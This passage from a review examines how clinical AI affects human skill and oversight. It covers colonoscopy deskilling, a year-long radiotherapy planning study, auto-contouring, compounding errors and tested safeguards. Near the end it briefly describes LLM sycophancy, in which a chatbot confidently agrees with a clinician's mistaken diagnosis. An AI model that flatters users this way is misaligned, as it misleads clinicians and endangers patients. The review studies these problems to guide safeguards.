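The simplest way to lose a skill is through lack of practice. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An endoscopist who used AI for every examination for ten years might similarly lose the ability to find polyps without it, but no study has followed anyone for that long.

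AI could also change how endoscopists search. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen with AI support. The radiologists in Gommers' study likewise looked at less of the breast. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists in Israel, wrote in a letter about the Polish study that endoscopists may start to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. This could explain the Polish result only if the narrower search became a habit that persisted when the AI was off.

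A third possibility is that endoscopists come to rely on AI for some of their vigilance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly have AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. Their study didn't measure attention, so it can't test this. But the idea fits the speed of the fall in Poland and the absence of a lasting loss in Norway better than lack of practice does.

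van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish paper, offer a more favourable reading. They call it "skill reallocation": if the AI reliably looks for polyps, the endoscopist can concentrate on exposing more of the bowel lining and judging which growths matter. This could be a good trade, but there was no clear sign of it in Poland on the days without AI. The number of advanced adenomas didn't rise, and the share of examinations that failed to reach the far end of the bowel went from 0.5% to 1.2%, though that is a difference of only a few patients.

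AI may also distract endoscopists while it is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese endoscopists had found more cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and argues that the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching missed. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook something that large because the AI has drawn a box elsewhere on the screen. The reply is convincing on that point, although a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

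### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing clinicians with their own earlier performance. Trainees have no earlier performance, so to detect never-skilling, where people never learn the skill, researchers have to compare those who trained with AI to those who trained without it, and test both groups with the AI off.

Almost nobody has measured how well endoscopists detect adenomas without AI after using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI increased detection. The review identifies performance without AI after training as the priority question for future research. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI could act as a crutch,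 hiding a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

There is a little evidence against never-skilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared endoscopists in Poland who had trained with AI to those who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on quality measures when working independently. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could have produced the difference.

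In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists improved while they had AI but kept no clear benefit after its removal, so using it doesn't seem to have made them more skilled. But they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they started, so the trial can't show what happens to complete beginners.

A randomised trial in another field adds to the concern. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Lenharo. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial tested learning from one short task, whereas colonoscopy training lasts much longer and includes supervision.

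Mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes AI as having a smaller or inconsistent benefit for finding sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer. A trainee who learned what a polyp looks like mainly from the AI's boxes might become very good at spotting ordinary adenomas but keep missing these flat lesions. The trainee would then make the same mistakes as the AI and be of little use as a check on it.

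The adenoma detection rate, the standard measure of quality, could miss this entirely. Budzyń and colleagues, like many researchers, didn't count sessile serrated lesions towards it, so a mis-skilled endoscopist could still have an excellent rate. To detect the problem, researchers would need to test whether endoscopists who trained with AI miss the same kinds of lesions as the AI, and miss them more often than other endoscopists do. None of these colonoscopy studies tested for this.

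### Whether the loss matters

Medicine has given up skills before without much regret, as Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, noted in an interview for Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a patient's heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as doctors did in the eighteenth century, but patients are better off with stethoscopes. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators and autopilot.

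AI also does better than physicians on some diagnostic tests. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a study, published in *Science*, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. If a system is that much better at a task, maintaining the human skill might not be worth the time, which doctors could spend learning something that helps patients more.

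HMP Global Learning Network reports a large US study, presented at a 2026 conference, in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. If AI halves these cancers, a small loss of unaided skill would be worth accepting. But other things may also have changed between the two periods. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

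These arguments depend on the doctor and the AI together doing at least as well as the doctor did alone. There is no sign of that in Poland, where the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% for the same endoscopists before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. If AI caused the fall in unaided detection, using it for every patient might not have made up for that fall.

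A loss of skill would also change how to read the trials in AI's favour. A trial run at the Polish centres in the second period would have found detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a gain of about three points. That would have been the correct comparison for endoscopists deciding whether to use AI on a given day, but it would not have shown that both groups were doing worse than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. The explanation would apply only to trials in which the same endoscopists worked both with and without AI, and only if the deskilling effect is real.

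Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London who published an editorial on the Polish study, gave Rosenbluth a different reason to keep the skill. Unlike a stethoscope, an AI can perform differently as the world around it changes, so people need to supervise it over the long term. In Scotland, an upgrade to the mammography machines changed an AI's results. If an upgrade to a colonoscopy camera made the software miss more flat adenomas, the endoscopist would see fewer boxes and could easily conclude that the bowel was healthy. An endoscopist who still searched the whole lining might notice the missed growths.

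A hospital could discover that its AI has got worse by comparing it with a few skilled endoscopists who regularly work without it, so not every endoscopist needs to be able to find polyps without AI for that purpose. But during an examination, only the endoscopist doing it can find a growth that the software has missed. The endoscopist also still has to steer the camera, open up the folds and decide what to remove. Until software can do those things too, being able to find a polyp without AI is more valuable than being able to listen to a heart without a stethoscope.

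## A year with an AI treatment planner

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with radiotherapy staff who were getting used to AI planning software. They recorded in detail what people did and said, but measured very little. The Polish colonoscopy records, by contrast, show how many patients had an adenoma detected, but not what the endoscopists noticed about their own work.

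The software, which the researchers give the pseudonym RadPlan, was a commercial product in its first 12 months of routine use at a North American hospital system with five sites. The researchers worked with 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff work and asked them to think aloud.

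### What RadPlan predicts

A dosimetrist has no single right plan to aim for, because sparing one organ can mean giving more radiation to another. Finding a beam arrangement can take hours and relies heavily on the planner's experience, according to Stony Brook University's *AI Model from Stony Brook Helps Doctors Plan Safer Radiation Treatments*, which describes a different dose-prediction tool.

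RadPlan predicts radiation doses and produces a first plan for staff to review and adjust. The predictions appear as a band on a dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. The graph also shows the dose in the actual plan, the target in the treatment protocol and the best achievable dose, which can only be estimated because nobody can try every possible plan.

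A prediction like this can influence when a dosimetrist stops trying to improve a plan. In this invented example, the software is too pessimistic about how well a plan can spare a patient's salivary gland:

| | Share of the gland receiving 30 Gy or more |
|---|---|
| Limit in the protocol | 50% |
| Predicted range | 42–46% |
| First plan | 44% |
| Plan that two more attempts would have produced | 35% |

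The first plan meets the limit and matches the prediction, so the dosimetrist could reasonably accept it. The patient may end up with a drier mouth than necessary, but nobody will know without a better plan to compare it with.

### From four draft plans to two

In the early months, planning was 15% faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff said they felt more confident. One administrator called the numbers "gold".

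The researchers saw that one dosimetrist, who normally drafted three or four plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's version. She later said she might be skipping some of her usual tinkering because the software was so fast and its plans were decent. Her plans stayed within acceptable limits.

By about the third month, some staff were talking about "intuition rust". An oncologist with 16 years' experience said he used to sense immediately when something was off in a complex plan, but now did so less often. A physicist with 21 years' experience said RadPlan's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect.

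By month nine, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they were slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch. They managed it, but it took longer than it used to and they felt uncomfortable.

Experienced staff felt rusty too, but they seemed to know when to distrust RadPlan. An oncologist with 20 years' experience ignored its plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. For simple tumours and standard protocols, even sceptics thought it rational to trust RadPlan and move faster.

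Ehsan and colleagues found that less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure, even in complex cases. The researchers were most concerned about newer dosimetrists who had not fully learned to plan by hand before RadPlan arrived, a case of never-skilling. They did not compare the plans that novices and veterans approved, so the evidence for this difference is only their impression and what staff told them.

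### Why the hospital's figures looked good

The hospital measured how well staff worked with RadPlan switched on. Dosimetrists can lose some of their ability to plan by hand without affecting those results, as long as the software keeps running and produces good plans.

Less thorough work may have improved the figures. If a dosimetrist spends an hour on each draft, stopping at two drafts instead of four saves two hours, even if the software doesn't speed up either draft. The paper doesn't report how much of the 15% came from this. Confidence is also a poor measure, since people may feel surer of a plan just because the software suggested it.

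One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. The question was fair, because the extra drafts were a waste of time if RadPlan's first plan is nearly always as good as the best of four. Manual skill matters when the software is unavailable or produces a poor plan that somebody has to notice. Ehsan and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

A hospital could find out what it is losing by having dosimetrists complete the full set of drafts for a random sample of patients and checking whether the later ones are better. It could also time how long it takes to make some plans without AI, both before it installs the software and every few months afterward.

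### A record of who changed the plan

Staff wanted help deciding when to rely on RadPlan, so the researchers added a panel that showed who had done what to a plan, when and why. They call this approach "Social Transparency". A colleague's note might explain, for example, that a patient from abroad needed a different treatment because of visa restrictions, which RadPlan could not have taken into account. Only clinicians, not managers, could see the panel, and they could hide their names.

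Staff said the panel helped them resist following the AI blindly. Seeing colleagues override RadPlan reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a sign that they were becoming less vigilant. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that the AI had missed. According to Ehsan and colleagues, the team also used the log to prevent a staff cut.

The 23 violations are the closest thing to an error count in the study, but the figure comes from one person. The paper doesn't report how many plans the team reviewed, how serious the violations were or how many of them staff would have caught without the panel.

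The timing suggests that the panel did not solve the problem of lost skill. Staff had been using it for several weeks by the third workshop, which the paper dates to month five in one place and month six in another, and the dosimetrists reported a decline in their skills in month nine. The panel may have slowed the decline, or it may have made people more careful reviewers without maintaining their ability to plan, since reading a colleague's reasons for changing a plan is not the same as practising making one.

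A minority of staff had invented habits that did involve practice. One person made at least one plan a week without RadPlan. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. An oncologist outlined organs by hand once a week and recorded the session as quality assurance. Another reviewed a case with the AI off whenever they had made three quick approvals in a row.

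These habits take little extra work, and the weekly plan directly exercises the skill that dosimetrists said they were losing. But nobody tested whether the staff who adopted them kept their skills better than their colleagues did, and those staff may have been the most conscientious to begin with.

Ehsan and colleagues later developed these ideas into a framework for spotting and reversing skill loss, with measures such as alerts for instant approvals and monthly planning drills without AI. Seven healthcare professionals and ten software professionals evaluated it by applying it to scenarios they had written themselves. They found it useful, but no department put it into practice during the evaluation.

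### How much the accounts can prove

The study's main strength is that the researchers observed the change as it happened. They saw the dosimetrist cut back on drafts before she described it as a problem. They had also spent months building trust with radiotherapy staff, many of whom saw AI as a threat and the researchers as its representatives. People who trust an interviewer are probably more willing to admit that they approve plans too quickly.

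But the researchers' questions may have shaped the answers. They asked staff how "sharp" their intuition felt and whether they had strategies to keep their skills from rusting. The same people also discussed the issue repeatedly in workshops, so they could have picked up a memorable phrase such as "intuition rust" from one person and used it to describe their own experience.

Some participants had another reason to emphasise the risks. They feared that managers would use AI to justify cutting jobs, and evidence that the hospital still needed human skill would help them argue against the cuts. This makes an independent measurement more important, though it doesn't mean they were wrong or insincere.

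The researchers hardly measured skill. The paper describes the workshop exercise as informal and gives no times for it before or after RadPlan. The study had no comparison group of dosimetrists working without the software. The researchers logged how staff used RadPlan, but the paper gives no figures for how quickly staff approved plans or how many alternatives they drafted over the year. No one measured harm to patients.

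The paper is also inconsistent about its participants. It calls one an oncologist but lists that person as a physicist, and it quotes two physicists who are missing from the list. A remark about having "unlearned" planning techniques appears to come from a dosimetrist in the workshop exercise, but the paper gives it a physicist's label. These may be labelling errors, but they make it harder to tell how many people in each job reported a loss.

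Other research found that doctors became more critical of AI plans when they started using them on patients. The University of Toronto (2021) reported that doctors selected significantly fewer AI-generated treatments for real patients than they had in a simulation. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a published debate about automated planning, Harms cites several studies in which physicians' preference for AI plans fell by several percentage points between testing and clinical use. These findings are compatible with what happened at the North American hospital, because staff could be cautious when they start using a tool and relax months later.

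The study is good evidence that some staff did less of their own planning and felt less able to do it, but weak evidence about how much skill they lost. It also can't show whether the loss would last, since a dosimetrist who is slow on the first manual plan in months might be back to full speed by the tenth.

### Five English centres that welcomed AI

Staff at five English cancer centres were much happier with AI that contours organs at risk. For the King's College London study *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 radiographers and dosimetrists, nine clinical scientists and eight oncologists. The centres had used the software for at least a year, and all 32 interviewees reported benefits.

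One scientist said outlining the organs used to take half an hour to two hours per patient, and the AI did it in five or ten minutes. Most interviewees found the work tedious and were glad to hand over the first draft. They still corrected the contours, and an oncologist still approved them. Baeza and colleagues call this a "partial discard", meaning that the professionals gave up the dull part of the task but kept their authority over the result.

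The interviewees knew that the software made mistakes. One oncologist estimated that about 2% of contours were so bad that it was better to start again. At a centre that treated some patients face down, the AI confused left and right and drew the top of the thigh bone as a little square outside the body.

Such errors by the AI reassured staff that they were still needed. But a thigh bone outside the body is an obvious error, and silent failures are harder to notice. Baeza and colleagues argue that professionals can judge a contour "at face value", but clinicians left some of the planted errors in the OSAIRIS contours.

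The two groups also gave similar answers about losing their software. An English oncologist said, "We cannot do without AI", and the North American dosimetrist said she would struggle without RadPlan. Baeza and colleagues interpret the answer as support for the tool, and Ehsan and colleagues as a sign of lost skill. Either interpretation could be right in both places, because people may miss a tool that saves them hours of work, that does work they can no longer do well, or both.

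The difference in task probably explains much of the difference in attitude. An English oncologist said that drawing around "lumps and bumps" was not where the profession's expertise lay. A radiographer said that half an hour saved on contouring could be spent perfecting the treatment plan. In North America, RadPlan took over part of the planning, the work the English radiographer wanted more time for.

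The two tools' outputs also differ in how reviewers can check them. A reviewer can compare an organ's contour with the scan underneath it, even if some edges are hard to see. A dose plan has no such reference, so judging it requires a sense of what a better plan might look like, which the North American staff said was getting rusty.

Length of use is a less likely explanation. The English centres had used AI for at least as long as the North American study lasted, and some RadPlan users became uneasy within three months. If longer use were the main cause, the English staff should have been more worried.

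The methods may explain some of the contrast. Baeza and colleagues interviewed each person once, after the centres had adopted AI, and asked mainly about everyday work and how it had changed. Someone who has slowly lost a skill may not mention it unless asked, or may not have noticed. Ehsan and colleagues asked about skill directly and returned throughout the year.

King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) concludes that AI's impact depends on the task, the workflow and the profession. This is a reasonable reading of staff views, but the study didn't test how well staff contour without AI. In a fairer comparison, researchers would ask the same staff the same questions about both tools, then test their contouring and planning with the AI off.

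### Learning to contour when AI draws first

Some junior staff at the English centres had only ever contoured with AI. Their senior colleagues said it was essential to teach newcomers to outline organs by hand before they use the software. The study didn't measure how much manual practice trainees got.

Practice matters because competence in radiation oncology is closely linked to repetition, supervision and the number of cases a trainee handles, according to *Redesigning residency training with artificial intelligence*. Contouring has provided a lot of that repetition. In a 2024 survey in German-speaking countries, a third of the 163 respondents said that trainee doctors were responsible for contouring organs at risk at their workplace (Vorbach, Putz and colleagues, 2025, *Contouring in transition*).

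Most trainees now encounter AI during this work. An abstract from ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, reports that in a survey of 149 residents, nearly all in France, 95% had worked with departments that used AI to contour organs at risk.

In Vorbach and colleagues' survey of clinicians, 92% of users found the software helpful, but 46.6% of all respondents thought that its increasing use would weaken residents' understanding of anatomy on cross-sectional scans. Residents and specialists did not differ significantly in their views. Only 12% of those invited took part, so the results may not represent the profession.

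*Auto-Contouring in Residency* describes a survey at one institution, where residents and their teachers disagreed about AI contouring. The teachers had found mistakes in the AI contours they reviewed and could not tell whether the residents knew about them. They also thought the residents were getting too little repetition. The residents believed AI had improved their understanding of anatomy, and said the time it saved improved their quality of life.

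*When it Comes to AI Auto-Contouring*, by Ghiam, examined more than 1,500 organ contours and found that residents made 97% of the edits before the senior doctor opened the case. This offers some reassurance that residents are checking the contours, but a record of edits leaves out any errors that both the resident and the senior doctor missed.

The best experimental evidence shows a benefit from AI, although it comes from qualified oncologists. In *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*, Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues (2024) studied 97 radiation oncologists from 23 institutions in low- and middle-income countries. They randomly assigned each institution to contour eight head and neck organs either by hand or with AI, and compared the results with contours agreed by experts.

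AI brought the contours of five organs closer to the experts' versions even before participants had any teaching. It also prevented large mistakes. Overlap was very poor (a Dice score below 0.4) for 2.5% of the contours drawn by hand and 0.2% of those drawn with AI. Five of the manual contours missed the organ completely, which Rasmussen and colleagues calculate would amount to one missed organ per 18 patients.

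The participants accepted 335 of the AI contours (24%) without edits. Only 100 of these scored above the average for participants who had contoured the same case in the same group. Some participants may therefore have accepted contours they could have improved, although the researchers note that participants had less reason to be careful because no patient's treatment depended on the result.

The study can't show whether AI weakens manual skill. One group used AI in all four rounds, and the other contoured by hand for two rounds and then switched to AI, so nobody went from AI back to manual work. A final round by hand would have allowed a comparison, but four practice cases are probably too few to cause much loss of skill.

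Until someone compares residents who trained with and without AI, training programmes have to weigh an uncertain loss of skill against the errors that AI prevents. Having beginners contour current patients' scans by hand may raise the risk of a large mistake. Practising on scans of past patients avoids that risk, and residents can see exactly where they went wrong if experts have already outlined the organs.

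## How the failures compound, and which safeguards have been tested

The seven cases come from different hospitals, and each study looked at one kind of failure. The cases differ in how easily somebody could have noticed the failure and in how good the evidence is.

| Case | What failed | What hid it | Who could have noticed | How long that took | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Grampian | An equipment upgrade pushed more of the AI's scores over its threshold | The AI still ranked women well | Anyone tracking its monthly recall rate | Years, because researchers were analysing old images | Measurement |
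| Clinic notes, UC Davis | 5.3% of drafts had a serious error | Fluent text, and omissions that left no gap | The physician who saw the patient | A median of 3.9 hours, for errors they noticed | Measurement, from physicians' own ratings |
| Oncology documents | Specialists missed about half of the planted errors | Well-written text | A reader who compared each statement with the rest of the document | Not reported | Experiment |
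| Mammograms, NHS readers | Readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI missed | No mark on the image | A reader who searched the unmarked areas | Minutes, or up to three years if the cancer waits for the next screening | Experiment |
| Bladder contours, Essen | Physicians left most of the AI's error in place | The dose plan takes the contour as given | Someone who drew the target from scratch | Not measured | Experiment |
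| Colonoscopy, Poland | Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Each examination looked normal | A hospital that tracked detection with the AI off | About three months of records | Measurement, with other possible causes |
| Treatment planning, North America | Dosimetrists drafted fewer plans and felt slower by hand | Planning was faster and the plans were acceptable | The dosimetrists themselves | Three to nine months | Observation and testimony |

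A careful reader could have found most of the planted errors from the document alone. To catch most of the other failures, people needed something to compare the output with, such as last month's recall rate, the conversation in the clinic or a contour drawn without AI. Collecting these comparisons takes time, and a department has little reason to do it while the output looks good.

### How one failure feeds the next

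If a radiotherapy department installs contouring software that is right nearly every time, a clinician who has found nothing to correct in fifty cases will probably look less closely at the next one. The department's records then show fewer corrections, which makes the software look better and makes it harder to justify time for review. Clinicians who rarely draw an organ from scratch may also slowly become less sure where its edges belong.

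Then a scanner upgrade shifts the software's contours. The reviewers correct only some of the new errors, so the records still suggest that the contours need little editing. Nobody has a reason to check them more closely, and the cycle continues.

There is fairly good evidence that people check output less when it is reliable. Clinicians at Imperial left more contours unedited over time, although part of that rise had harmless explanations. A dosimetrist at the North American hospital drafted fewer plans, and a physicist there told Ehsan and colleagues that the clunky older software had kept people thinking, whereas the new software was effortless to rely on too much.

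The evidence that less checking reduces skill is weaker. It rests mainly on the Polish colonoscopy study and the dosimetrists' self-reports, while the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no lasting loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly in the Polish study, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Less skilled reviewers seem to cope worse when the AI is wrong. In a Cologne study, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more often than very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, also found that those with more training were much less likely to follow wrong advice. But these studies compared people at different career stages, and an experienced clinician whose skills have declined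 may still do better than a beginner.

Drift is particularly dangerous when a reviewer has started to relax, because it tends to produce the same error in patient after patient. A radiotherapy study in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026) found that users of AI stayed somewhat alert to random errors but had become complacent about systematic ones. The researchers suggest that this was because time had passed, or because newer staff had no memory of the work before automation. If software draws every bladder two millimetres too small, a trainee who has seen only those contours may think they are correct.

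None of these studies followed one department through the whole cycle, and a dramatic failure could interrupt it. The physicist who complained about seamless software also said he had learned where the AI usually goes wrong by watching it fail and watching colleagues fix the result, but slow drift gives staff few chances to learn this way.

### The combined effect on errors

The table combines the error rate for AI drafts in the UC Davis pilot with the rate at which specialists caught errors in the experiment with oncology documents. It then doubles the error rate, as drift might, and halves the share of errors that reviewers catch.

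| | Drafts with a serious error, per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 53 | 47.8% | 28 |
| Drift doubles the errors | 106 | 47.8% | 55 |
| Reviewers catch half as many | 53 | 23.9% | 40 |
| Both | 106 | 23.9% | 81 |

Drift alone adds about 28 errors and weaker checking alone adds about 13. Together they add 53, because the less careful reviewers also face twice as many errors.

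This is an illustration, not an estimate for any clinic. The 5.3% that Taylor and colleagues measured comes mostly from family doctors and internists rating drafts of their own visits. It includes only errors that physicians noticed when asked to look, so the true rate is probably higher. The 47.8% that Targeted Oncology reports comes from oncology specialists reading synthetic discharge summaries, and a physician who remembers the visit might catch more.

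The doubling and halving are invented. The calculation also assumes that each draft has at most one serious error, that all errors are equally easy to catch, and that no pharmacist or colleague catches one later. An error that gets through leaves a wrong statement in the chart, which may or may not harm the patient.

A loss of vigilance increases missed errors most in departments whose reviewers were catching the most to begin with. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, halving that rate raises the share they miss from 10% to 55%. If the number of errors also doubles, 11 times as many get through, compared with about three times as many in the table.

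To keep the number at 28 after the errors double, reviewers would have to catch 74% of them instead of 47.8%. That may be possible, since clinicians removed 72% of the head and neck errors and 81% of the prostate errors that Constantinou and colleagues planted in contours. But the reviewers would have to improve after months of good output had given them reasons to relax.

### Safeguards with experimental results

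Several of the cases included a safeguard. New thresholds lowered the AI's recall rate in Grampian. The best LLM checkers found nearly all the planted errors in oncology documents. Planted errors also let researchers measure how well clinicians check contours. In Cyprus, one radiographer edited far more after seeing the team's editing record. Staff at the North American hospital made weekly plans by hand but did not measure whether this helped.

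UC Davis also showed that the error rate can be measured quickly, since physicians needed a median of 38 seconds to fill in Taylor's questionnaire for each draft. The health system plans to combine such ratings with the vendor's editing data, because a rise in unedited notes could be an early sign that physicians are reading less carefully.

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** did little to prevent anchoring in the Milan experiment. Radiologists ended up with the AI's wrong rating in 34% of readings when they judged first and 36% when they did not.

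How the first answer is handled may matter more than the order. In Milan, the radiologists could replace their first answers. In the Stockholm trial, any images a radiologist flagged went to a discussion, whatever the AI's score, and that process found 18 cancers that the AI had missed. This suggests that a recorded judgement protects patients better if disagreement with the AI triggers a second look than if one person can withdraw the judgement alone.

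Clinicians also have a reason to decide before consulting a chatbot. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician's mistaken tentative diagnosis can steer an LLM towards the same wrong answer, and how the LLM's confident agreement can then reassure the clinician. The paper suggests recording the clinician's and the LLM's judgements before sharing either, but presents this as an idea to test.

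To judge contours before seeing the software's version, clinicians have to draw them by hand, which loses the time the software saves. A department could ask for this only on a sample of patients, or on the few slices where an organ lies next to the tumour.

**Displays of uncertainty** are supposed to direct reviewers to the places where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested such a display with four oncologists in Sweden in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*. They trained ten versions of a contouring model on overlapping parts of the same data. Each version gave every small block of the scan a value from 0 to 1 for whether it belonged to the organ. The researchers measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the ten values, which is zero when all ten versions give the same value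 and reaches its maximum of about 0.5 when five give 0 and five give 1.

The oncologists corrected contours for 35 patients with prostate cancer. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same contours again with a colour map of the uncertainty laid over the scan. They edited half as many blocks as before in the parts of the prostate target where the uncertainty was low. Three of them also saved between 0.7 and 2 minutes per patient. The number of edits to the rectum showed no clear trend.

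For the prostate, the map mainly led the oncologists to leave the low-uncertainty areas alone, although the researchers had expected it to focus attention on the uncertain ones. Leaving those areas alone is a sensible way to save effort if the AI is right wherever its versions agree. But all ten versions were trained on patients from the same hospital and can share a mistake. If a change in the scanner made all ten draw an edge 4 mm too far in, the map would show low uncertainty there, and the oncologists would have less reason to correct it.

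Rogowski and colleagues warn that the map could cause overconfidence where the training data don't match local practice. They planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the map made the final contours safer. The oncologists always worked without the map first, so practice or a change of opinion over the four weeks could explain part of the difference.

**Explanations and training** have had disappointing results. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they used a systematically biased model. Showing them explanations of the model's output did not fully restore their accuracy. The heatmaps in Milan had better results, though practice may explain part of that.

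Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The training may have reduced the effect, but hospitals shouldn't assume that a course on automation bias will solve the problem.

### Safeguards with only indirect evidence

**Scheduled work without AI** is the obvious remedy for a skill that fades through lack of use. The colonoscopy studies offer some indirect, conflicting evidence. Endoscopists in both Yokohama and Poland did part of their work without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Regular practice without AI may therefore help but not be enough, particularly if people pay less attention on those days.

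A trial could randomly assign some departments to a weekly session without AI, then test staff in all the departments without AI after a year. The sessions need not take much time. OSAIRIS saved clinicians about 30 minutes per head and neck patient, so drawing the contours by hand for one patient in ten would give up about a tenth of the time saved.

Even so, managers may object to manual practice time. When a physicist at the North American hospital argued for it, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another participant proposed calling the practice sessions quality improvement, which the hospital already had to do.

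**Prompts that force a justification** would make clinicians write down why they accept or reject the AI's output. In a workshop run by Ehsan and colleagues, healthcare professionals devised such a rule for RadPlan. The software would block any plan approved without a written reason until a second clinician supplied one. They applied the rule only to an invented scenario, so its effect on errors is unknown.

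Writing a reason might make clinicians look again, but busy ones could paste in a stock phrase. If the software requires a reason only when someone overrides the AI, agreeing becomes the quicker option. A second clinician who starts from the same AI output may share the first one's mistake, as happened with the 13 physicians that Guberina and colleagues studied.

**Periodic skill tests** already exist in breast screening through the PERFORMS scheme. Testing readers without AI can reveal a loss of skill, but it can't show whether they use their skill when the AI is on. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers did well without AI, but when they used it they missed most of the cancers it failed to mark.

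A useful test would therefore have two parts, one with the AI off and one with AI output that contains known errors. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that departments keep a collection of faulty AI contours for training new users, and the second part could use cases from it. Testing might also encourage people to practise, but a trial would have to measure that effect separately.

### What professional bodies and regulators ask for

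The Royal College of Radiologists published its auto-contouring guidance in November 2024. Its recommendations have since appeared as journal consensus statements in *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026). The college asks reviewers to check every structure on every slice and from three directions, starting with the target and the organs beside it. It also asks departments to set aside time for this and to use checklists.

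This is good advice, but following it will use up some of the time that departments bought the software to save, and UK cancer centres are short of oncologists. The college also asks departments to keep a fully manual pathway in case the software fails, which requires staff who can still use it. A dosimetrist at the North American hospital doubted that staff would cope if RadPlan went down for a week.

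In an issue brief, the US agency AHRQ similarly advises hospitals to ask vendors about known failures and hallucination rates, add AI categories to their incident reports, and compare a tool's performance in use with the vendor's figures. The comparison is the most useful of these for silent failures, because staff can report an incident only after somebody notices it.

AHRQ takes its model from aviation. During the 1970s and 1980s, pilots went from controlling the aircraft by hand to monitoring the autopilot, and at first they missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skills. Airlines and manufacturers responded by making the systems clearer, establishing who was accountable and covering the automation's weaknesses in training. The comparison is encouraging, but an oncologist may wait years to learn that a contour was wrong, whereas a pilot usually learns of an autopilot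 error within minutes.

ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine also issued a joint guideline in 2024 on developing, validating and reporting AI models for radiotherapy. Much of it therefore concerns work done before a tool reaches the clinic.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) reports that the US FDA has mostly cleared radiotherapy AI for narrow tasks, such as contouring, where a person can readily oversee the result. The review also warns that planning models may become more vulnerable to drift if they stay the same while technology and practice change. The FDA lets manufacturers make updates they have described in advance. Its 2025 request for public comment asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but didn't require anyone to measure it.

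The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can override it and remain aware of automation bias. For AI in medical devices, these duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The trial that Sánchez describes gives reason to doubt how much awareness can achieve without other safeguards.

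### What a signature can and cannot catch

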